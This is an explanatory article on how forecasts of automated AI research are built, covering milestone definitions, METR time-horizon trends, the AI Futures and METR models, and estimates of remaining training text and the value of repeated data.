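# How evidence on data limits and reinforcement learning changes forecasts of automated AI research

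## What is being forecast, and what a median says

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The milestones here concern AI research itself, such as AI systems writing all the code at an AI company or running its research without people. Forecasters focus on these because an AI that can do AI research could help build its own successor, which might greatly speed up progress. They usually publish a timeline as a median estimate, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached.

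Medians from the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved years later and then years earlier within about nineteen months. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that equals top experts at nearly all mental work from 2028 to December 2030, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In November 2026, his colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. New evidence explains some of this movement, and changes of model and definition explain some of it too. To separate them, one has to know what event each date refers to.

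### The milestones

The easiest of the milestones is the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could meet this definition and still employ engineers, since it only has to value them less than the AI. For modelling, the project uses a stricter definition from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in which the AI alone, using 5% of the company's computing power, must get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI. People would still choose research directions, pick which experiments to run and interpret the results, a skill that the forecasters call research taste.

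Forecasts from early 2025 used a harder coding milestone, the superhuman coder. To qualify, an AI has to match a company in which every coder is as good as the best one, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies. A "coding" date from *AI 2027* and an AC date from 2026 therefore refer to different events.

With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), research taste no longer has to come from people either. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe SAR as roughly the point where a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world with no AI. People could still decide what the company should build, or whether it should carry on at all, but the research would not need them. An SAR may well be narrow, since the definition doesn't require ability in unrelated fields such as tax law.

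Thomas Kwa uses a different metric in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He tracks *f*, the fraction of AI research and development tasks that AI can perform, and forecasts when *f* will pass 99%. In his model, *f* approaches 100% but never reaches it, and people work only on the tasks that remain. If AI finishes its share almost instantly, the labour side of research runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast as before. That is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%, so most of the gain comes from the last few percentage points. Research output rises much less than labour speed, because experiments also need computing power.

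Strictly, 99% automation is a weaker condition than SAR, since people still do 1% of the work. But Kwa does not separate coding from research taste, and he treats his result as a forecast of AC or SAR without saying which. So his median of 2032 is only loosely comparable with the AI Futures Project's dates.

The hardest milestone is what the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To meet the test in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not automate them all at once, since there may not be enough chips, and it need not do physical work. The project's forecasters use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean TED-AI in their records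 of past forecasts. Others define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey whose median is 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also clarified in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Their supporting documents had previously implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters were assuming none.

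### How companies build a frontier model

A language model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's software has the model predict the next token (about three quarters of an English word) in a passage of text, then shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting well requires grammar, facts, programming conventions and some reasoning, so the model learns these too. Pretraining uses up text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. A developer can reuse text, but the model learns less from a repeat than from new text of the same quality.

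Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. RL works most easily on checkable tasks, where a program can mark the result right or wrong, such as proofs or code that has to pass tests. Developers need a supply of training environments rather than written answers. Each environment is a set of tasks with the tools to attempt them and an automatic marker. A programming environment might contain a faulty piece of software, a way to edit and run it, and tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. If the tasks are too easy or too hard, every attempt gets the same score and the model learns nothing, so developers must keep building new environments as models improve.

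Models trained in this way on mathematics and code are called reasoning models. They learn to write out long working before they answer, because attempts in which the model breaks a problem into steps and catches its own errors score better. Developers can also use more computation on the answer itself, by having the model write longer working for a hard question or try it several times and keep the best attempt. This takes additional chip time for every question.

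All of these stages run on chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds methods that achieve the same result with half as much, its effective compute quadruples.

Forecasters are most unsure about text and training environments, and they adjusted their December 2025 forecasts by hand to account for both. Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for AC. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and data shortages that it leaves out. In the same post, Kokotajlo suspected that progress had been faster since 2024 because companies were scaling up RL, which they could not keep doing at that pace once RL made up most of their training compute.

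### Time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

To extrapolate progress, a forecaster needs a measure that stays comparable from one model to the next. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are poorly suited to this because models soon score close to the maximum and the replacement benchmark uses a different scale. METR avoided this problem by ranking tasks according to how long they take a skilled person.

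*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how the original 2025 study worked. The researchers pooled three sets of tasks, mostly from software and machine learning. The shortest were 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. The longest were in RE-Bench, whose problems are so hard that most experts can only "make progress" on them in eight hours. The researchers measured how long people needed, ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. This was about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, five minutes for an early GPT-4 and roughly 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the study. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached about five hours, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again*.

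Five hours here is the time a person would need. The model may finish in minutes, and it fails half the time on tasks of that length. Forecasters who want more reliability use the 80% horizon, which is shorter for the same model. One doubling means the model can handle tasks twice as long at the same success rate. Because doublings compound, the doubling time matters a good deal. A five-hour horizon grows to about 16 hours in a year if it doubles every seven months, and to 40 hours, a working week, if it doubles every four months.

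METR measures the time horizon on tasks that are tidier than the work an SAR would have to take over, which limits what a forecaster can infer from it about research. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale up to 16, and the average was 3.2, with no task above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes this gap to automatic marking, which favours clear-cut tasks. Kokotajlo has two more technical complaints. The people who set the human times for the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, which makes the scale uneven. The curve-fitting can also lower a model's horizon when the model improves on tasks of one length. He doubts that either makes a huge difference, and still regards the trend as the best single source of evidence.

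The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Because the benchmarks have models in common, the index can place two models on the same scale even if no single benchmark tested both.

A point on this scale has to be interpreted through the pace of progress, because it has no natural meaning like an hour of work. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best models at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year, so one point corresponds to about three and a half weeks of progress. The project also assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, which lets it convert a benchmark score into effective compute, the quantity its forecasting model uses. However, a five-point gap between two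 AI models doesn't show which tasks only the better one can do.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version, AECI, which also leans towards checkable work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), describes it as a total over many tests, most of which have clear goals and verifiable results. The article adds that the measured rate of progress depends on how the questions' difficulty is estimated.

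### Median, mode and interval

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over many years, and the published date is one point in that distribution. The figures below are invented, but their shape is typical.

| Milestone arrives in | Probability | Total by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 15% | 43% |
| 2030 | 12% | 55% |
| 2031 | 9% | 64% |
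| 2032 | 7% | 71% |
| 2033–2035 | 10% | 81% |
| 2036–2040 | 9% | 90% |
| after 2040, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028, although its probability is only 18%. The median is the point where the running total of probability passes 50%, which happens during 2030. The 80% interval leaves out 10% of the probability at each end and runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2040.

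The mode falls before the median because the distribution is lopsided. Only 10% of the probability lies before 2028 and 72% lies after it, so the halfway point comes some way after the peak. The tail is long because arrival cannot be in the past but can be indefinitely late. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project also attributed the long tail to slower projected growth in compute and the number of researchers in later years, which spreads the uncertainty over more years.

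Real forecasts can be more lopsided than the table shows. The median of Lifland's December 2025 distribution for AC was mid-2032, five years after the 10th percentile (mid-2027) and more than fifty years before the 90th (2085).

Two forecasters can also disagree less than they seem to. In November 2026 Lifland and his co-authors wrote that SAR would likely arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi put the chance of that a little under 50%, but he would also be surprised to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028. His median must therefore be somewhere in 2028, perhaps a year after theirs.

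*AI 2027* caused the best-known confusion. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, but the authors kept its events in 2027 because that was still his mode and, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, "because it would be annoying to change". Other members of the team had later medians, some in the early 2030s. When the project released its new model at the end of 2025, the Guardian and several other newspapers compared the old mode with a third kind of number, the date the model produces when every parameter is set to its median. This date can differ significantly from the median of the model's simulations. The newspapers also presented it as Kokotajlo's view, although the parameters were Lifland's.

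## How a forecasting model turns trends into a date

### Extrapolating the time horizon

The simplest forecast needs only the time horizon of the best current model, the horizon at which the forecaster would count the milestone as reached, and the doubling time:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. METR (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If the target is 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year, the horizon has to grow 167-fold, which takes about 7.4 doublings.

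The doubling time depends on how far back the trend line goes. METR (2026) fitted three trend lines when it released version 1.1 of its task suite in January 2026.

| Trend line covers models since | Doubling time | Time for 7.4 doublings | 2,000-hour horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 22 months | November 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 32 months | September 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 48 months | January 2030 |

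The 89-day line covers the period in which companies trained reasoning models, so it may be the best guide to current methods. But it is fitted to the fewest models. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the line since 2023 and none for the line since 2024.

METR's choice of tasks also affects the slope. With the previous version of the suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. On the new suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the line became steeper. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less, so the January doubling times, which predate it, are probably slightly too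 short.

The starting value is very uncertain, but it affects the date less than the choice of doubling time does. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite and left few that could set an upper bound on its ability. At 89 days per doubling, a true value of 66 hours would bring the date forward to April 2027, and a true value of 5 hours would push it back to March 2028. Those dates are eleven months apart, while the choice between METR's doubling times moves the date by more than two years.

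All of these dates are for a 50% success rate. METR's fitted curve shows what a stricter standard would cost:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h*, the success rate is one half. The success rate is 80% for tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which for Opus 4.6 is a little over an hour. If a forecaster's threshold is a 2,000-hour horizon at 80% reliability, the 80% horizon must therefore double nearly 11 times. Even at 89 days per doubling, that takes until autumn 2028, provided the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one.

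The curve's shape also affects the starting value. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. In the original data, the model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

The calculation also applies only to tasks like METR's. None of them would take a person more than 30 hours, so a 2,000-hour target is over 60 times longer than anything in the suite. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. A 2,000-hour horizon would not mean that an AI could work alone for a year, a misreading that METR (2026) warns against.

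### From the calendar to causes: the AI Futures Model

AI progress depends on how many chips a company has, how many researchers it employs and how much its own AI helps them. Each of these can start growing faster or slower, which extrapolating by date doesn't account for. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project introduced in December 2025, starts from the METR trend but forecasts progress from these factors instead of from the date.

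The forecasters supply projections of the leading company's compute and human staff. In the model, the company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders. The supply of AI labour therefore grows with the number of chips, and also with the capability of the AI coders. The rest of the model depends on effective compute, which adjusts compute for software efficiency, the gain from better algorithms.

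The forecasters then decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs. They choose the time horizon they think an AC would have and convert the METR trend into effective compute. If the horizon doubles three times in a year in which effective compute grows thirteenfold, each doubling takes about 2.4 times as much effective compute. The model extends this relation until it reaches the required horizon. If chip purchases slow down later, each doubling takes longer.

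No measurement determines the time horizon an automated coder (AC) would need. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether an AC would need a hundred years. His median estimate was three years of work, which he cut to one year in April 2026 because Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project.

The forecasters also have to decide whether doublings get easier. They argue that an AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which a trend that doubles at a constant rate never reaches. So they prefer a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. Suppose effective compute grows steadily, the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The 7.4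 doublings then take 22 months instead of 30, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The argument supports an eventual upturn but doesn't show when it starts, and users of the model can choose a plain exponential instead.

Once the AC level is fixed, the model can calculate how much coding AI does before reaching it. The fraction of coding tasks that AI can perform follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve's ceiling is slightly above 100%, so AI can do every coding task at some finite level of effective compute. Until then, the tasks left to people slow down the rest of the work. For example, almost unlimited AI labour for writing tests barely compensates for a shortage of people to design the system.

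Faster coding lets the company set up more experiments, but the experiments need chips. The model therefore combines coding labour and experiment compute so that increasing only one gives diminishing returns, and research speed would stay finite even if coding were infinitely fast.

Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. Lifland estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher does. AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives when that taste matches the top human researcher's. The gap between AC and SAR is short if AI already has good taste when it takes over coding, or if its taste improves quickly. The gap is longer if a shortage of chips delays experiments.

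These steps form a loop. More and better experiments raise software efficiency, which raises effective compute, which automates more coding and improves research taste. But each gain in efficiency takes more research than the last. The project's April 2025 model left out both this effect and experiment compute, so it overstated how much early automation would speed up progress. In August 2026 the forecasters also added a delay, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method.

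The software steps through the loop from the present and records when each milestone is reached. It repeats this many times, drawing parameters at random from the ranges the forecaster considers plausible. The median of the resulting dates is the model's forecast, which the forecaster then adjusts by hand.

### Anchoring the model to uplift and revenue

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues no longer wanted to depend on the time horizon alone. They disagreed with others about how superexponential its trend was, and they weren't sure that any finite horizon corresponded to an AC. They therefore added two other ways to set the effective compute an AC needs.

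The method they prefer uses coding uplift, which is how many times as fast a company's software engineers work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at AC at 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for AC. The doubling time is largely a judgement. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about three and a half months after a correction for one unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo lengthened this partly because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

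This anchor is easier to interpret than the time horizon. An uplift of 20 describes something that happens inside an AI company, whereas it's hard to say what a three-year horizon would look like there. But uplift is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the same engineers would have worked without AI.

In the full model, the present uplift and its doubling time determine the automation curve for coding. That curve gives the level of effective compute at which AI alone could do all the coding. The resulting uplift at AC is usually higher than Kokotajlo's 20, with a median of 32, because the model doesn't account for coding tasks that AI can complete, but less efficiently than people do. Using 32 instead of 20 with his other numbers would add three to four months to his forecast.

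The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, about a year's gain in the index. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow and use a five- to sevenfold increase per year as the current rate. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on how many chips a company uses to serve customers and how much it charges them, which have little to do with whether AI can replace its engineers.

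Each forecaster runs the model separately with each anchor and combines the results as a weighted mixture:

P(AC by a given date) = *w*₁*P*(uplift) + *w*₂*P*(time horizon) + *w*₃*P*(revenue)

The weights add up to 1, and each *P* is the probability of AC by that date under one anchor. For example, with illustrative weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and illustrative probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, the combined probability is 52.5%. The forecasters chose their own weights and gave the most weight to uplift.

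All the anchors produced similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for each anchor and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters. Every version uses the same projections of compute and staff, so an error in those projections would move all the dates in the same direction.

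For the project's November 2026 forecast, Lifland and colleagues started from a broader measurement, METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Because the estimate covers all of the company's research, it bears directly on how strong the model's feedback loop already is.

### METR's simpler model

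In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, Thomas Kwa reduced the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to 8. He left out the time horizon because he considered it too poorly defined to rely on so heavily. His model tracks *f*, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can perform.

One equation relates this fraction to effective compute, which is compute *C* multiplied by software efficiency *S*:

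*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*CS* / *E*)^*v*

The left side is the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it cannot. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. Kwa chose this S-shaped curve because it is simple and because each gain in capability should automate a constant share of the remaining tasks once AI does most of the work. Going from 90% to 99% automation therefore takes about as much growth in effective compute as going from 50% to 90%.

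The other equation describes how fast software efficiency improves:

rate of change of *S* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*L* is human labour, which goes entirely to the remaining fraction 1 − *f* of tasks. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises.

Kwa's ranges make compute much more important than labour, with α at about 0.2 in the middle of those ranges. When *f* rises from 40% to 99%, people can put 60 times as much effort into each remaining task, but this multiplies research output by only about 2.4.

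Kwa assumes that human labour doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029, then the yearly factor is 2 in 2030 and falls gradually to 1.25 in 2058. Software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, and *f* starts between 25% and 50%. He calls these values educated guesses, which he took from other forecasting models and from asking around.

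A simplified calculation shows how a date follows from them. It starts from *f* = 40% in January 2026 and uses the middle of Kwa's range for *v*. To reach 99%, effective compute has to grow about 1.5 million times. At the initial rate of 2.6 × 5 = 13 times a year, this takes about five and a half years, until mid-2031. As with the time horizon, the date depends on how much growth is needed and how fast it happens. In the full model the growth rate varies, since automation raises it while slower compute growth and harder research lower it. Kwa ran many simulations with parameters drawn at random from their ranges, and the median date for 99% automation was in 2032.

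Kwa meant most of his simplifications to be conservative. His model has no superexponential trend, and more labour on automated tasks never makes up for the tasks that people still do. AI also never does all of the work, whereas the AI Futures Model's curve for coding has a ceiling of 105%, a number Kwa finds somewhat arbitrary. One simplification makes his dates earlier, because in his equation a given percentage increase in compute always raises research output by a fixed percentage, even if labour stays the same. Infinite compute would therefore give infinite progress, which Lifland finds implausible. Kwa replies that infinite compute might well allow almost unlimited progress, and that the balance between labour and compute shifts too little in the relevant years to affect the result much.

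Kwa found the agreement between the two models reassuring, and it suggests that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't depend on the AI Futures Model's more elaborate parts. But the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because his compute projection after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model and both models relate automation to effective compute through a similar curve. Kwa doesn't put much weight on the exact year. He also sees little prospect of testing his model on the past, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

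### Where data and reinforcement learning enter

Neither model has a separate term for training text or for reinforcement learning (RL). In the AI Futures Model, progress in data implicitly keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Kwa's equations contain only labour, compute and software efficiency, so data cannot run out in that model. Evidence about data or RL can therefore change the forecast date only by changing the growth rate of effective compute or the slope that a forecaster fits to a past trend.

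If developers ran short of new text, additional training compute would improve AI models less than it used to. Software efficiency in the forecasting models is measured by what an AI can do with a given amount of training compute, so the shortage would appear as slower efficiency growth. In the simplified version of Kwa's calculation, reducing that growth from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year would move 99% automation from mid-2031 to summer 2033. But a fitted trend can only reflect a shortage that has already slowed new models, so a forecaster who expects one later has to add its effect separately.

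RL creates the opposite problem, because its gains are already in the data. If RL has improved recent models, it has also made the recent trend steeper, and anyone who extrapolates that trend assumes the boost will continue indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. Kokotajlo suspected something similar in December 2025. If the horizon doubles every 89 days for one more year after February 2026 and every 196 days after that, it reaches 2,000 hours in November 2028, a year later than if the faster pace had continued.

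Kokotajlo also considered that the steeper slope since 2024 could be the start of a superexponential rise, in which case each doubling should take less time than the last. He leaned against this because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including ones that nobody expects to rise superexponentially. A general boost from RL would explain all of these speedups. The same data are therefore consistent with either a slowdown or further acceleration, depending on what caused the steeper slope, and the model can't be used to tell which to expect because it contains only the slope.

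The forecasters express their view through their estimate of the present doubling time. In December 2025 their median was 5.5 months. By April 2026 new models had stayed on the faster trend and METR had released its revised suite, so Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. These estimates are close to the doubling time of METR's trend since 2023 and well above the 89 days of its trend since 2024, so the forecasters are giving the recent speed only partial weight.

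In Kwa's model, a gain from RL would make software efficiency grow faster. If efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of fivefold, the simplified calculation would give a date of spring 2030. This holds only if the gain helps with research as much as earlier gains did. If RL mostly improves performance on checkable tasks, the same increase in measured ability would automate fewer research tasks, and *v* would have to be lower. Kwa lists how effective compute relates to the automation of real tasks as one of his two main uncertainties.

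There is a reasonable case for leaving data and RL out of the model. Kwa notes that companies have scaled up pretraining, training on human feedback, RL for longer tasks and computation used when answering, each in turn, and he thinks one or two more such methods could keep progress going. If so, the overall trend is more dependable than any of its parts, because developers switch to another method when one stops producing gains. The AI Futures Project uses a similar rule of thumb, that a trend is likely to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. But each new method has to arrive in time and be about as productive as the last, and a smooth curve through past results doesn't guarantee either.

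The forecasters' corrections outside the model also differ in direction. In August 2026 Lifland again moved his forecast slightly later to account for data shortages, mainly in case developers cannot fully rely on AI-generated text. Halstead instead mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" (apparently unused room for larger pretraining runs), which could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

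## How much training text is left, and what repeating it is worth

A forecaster who corrects for data shortages by hand has to judge when developers will run short of text and how much that would slow them down. Researchers have made rough estimates of both.

### Why more compute needs more text

Researchers track pretraining by its loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. It falls predictably as models and datasets grow:

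*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) puts *E* at 1.87, *A* at 521, *B* at 1,488 and both exponents at 0.353 for C4, a large collection of web pages.

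Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer can use additional compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Reaching a given loss takes the least compute when both grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A hundredfold increase in compute then calls for ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text.

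If there is no more text, extra compute can only shrink the *A*/*N*^α term. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.37 trillion tokens, close to the best split for its compute, each of the two terms adds about 0.077 to the loss. With a hundred times the compute and enough text, both terms would fall to 0.034. If the developer instead uses all the compute for a larger model trained on the same text, the model term falls to 0.015 but the text term stays at 0.077. The resulting loss is what an 18-fold increase in compute would have achieved with enough text. Another hundredfold increase in compute raises that equivalent only to 41-fold, and even unlimited compute could not raise it above 51-fold. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the model is trained on the text only once.

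### The estimated stock

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper revised in 2024. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, the first version projected that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. The revision covers all public text written by people and gives a median date of 2028 for running out. It also draws on experiments from 2023 showing that well-filtered web pages can train a better model than hand-picked sources, and that models can usefully train on the same text several times.

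"Will We Run Out of Data?" starts with the size of Google's index, which it puts at 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and a token takes about four bytes. Multiplying these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, has a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The paper also estimates that internet users have uploaded 3,100 trillion tokens of text in total, including text that search engines cannot reach, and treats this as an upper bound.

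Much of this text is too poor to be useful. The authors think developers can train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making the model noticeably worse. In one experiment they cite, training on about a tenth of the original Common Crawl data gave the best results, and adding the rest seemed no better than repeating that tenth.

They then multiplied the remaining text by three to five, because developers can repeat it. In a summary of the revision, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) put this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes the gain from repetition, so a forecaster who adds more for repetition counts that gain twice. Applying the 10–40% range to the median of 510 trillion tokens gives only about 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens worth training on.

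Villalobos and colleagues estimated when training text would run out by comparing the stock with the growth of training datasets. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest datasets would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years, roughly matching the effective stock Villalobos and colleagues expected by then. They weighted this trend equally with a projection based on future compute. Their median year for using the whole stock is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

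Because demand grows so quickly, even large errors in the estimated stock change the date it runs out only a little. A stock twice as large would last about ten months longer, and the range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens corresponds to 2.6 years of growth in demand. Similarly, a method that makes the available text as useful as *k* times as much text would delay that date by log *k* / log 2.4 years, provided that demand keeps growing 2.4-fold a year.

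The date also depends on developers using about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that minimises training compute alone. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train deployed models at this ratio. They often train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters used about ten times as many tokens per parameter as this ratio, and the version with 8 billion used close to a hundred times as many. Villalobos and colleagues considered five times this ratio reasonable for frontier models. With the same compute, such a model has fewer parameters and is trained on √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, which brings the date forward by about a year, to 2027.

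Later estimates are similar. In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI still estimates the stock of public text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and expects that training runs could use all of it before 2030. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl has over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, close to the 130 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. The web is growing too slowly to change the date much. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, use a growth rate of 3% a year for web text, compared with a fourfold yearly increase in pretraining compute.

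However, *AI in 2030* also suggests that demand for human text may grow more slowly than it used to, because developers are moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs far less human text, but it does need a supply of training environments.

### What a repeated pass is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how much a model gains from reading the same text again. They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, which leads to this approximation:

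effective data = *U* + *U* · *R*\* · (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. *R*\* describes how quickly repeats lose their value, and the best fit was 15.39. With four passes, *R* = 3, so the four passes are worth 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−0.195)), or about 3.7, passes over new text.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh passes | Average value of a pass |
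|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 83% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| unlimited | 16.4 | – |

The table's rows for few repetitions have good experimental support. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, four passes delay the point at which it runs out by a year and a half, and unlimited repetition would delay it by just over three years.

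The rows for high repetition are less reliable. With enough repetition, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this but left most of those runs out of the fit, because their formula can only represent gains levelling off, not performance getting worse. They expected better training settings to prevent overfitting.

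Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats without assuming a formula for it. For each model size, they trained models on different amounts of fresh text. They then trained models of the same size on repeated text and looked up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A second pass was worth between 87% and 102% as much as the same amount of fresh text, which agrees with the earlier study. But about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare this way ended with a higher loss than a model that had read the same text only once.

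They also found that repeated text loses value much sooner than in the older formula. With a training budget of up to 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, repeated tokens were on average worth half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes, compared with about 25 in the older formula. At the smaller budget, five passes over a text would therefore be worth one pass over about three times as much fresh text, instead of the 4.5 times that the formula gives. If this also holds for frontier models, the right multiplier for the text stock is near the bottom of the three-to-five range that Villalobos and colleagues used, and text runs out up to seven months earlier than at the top of that range.

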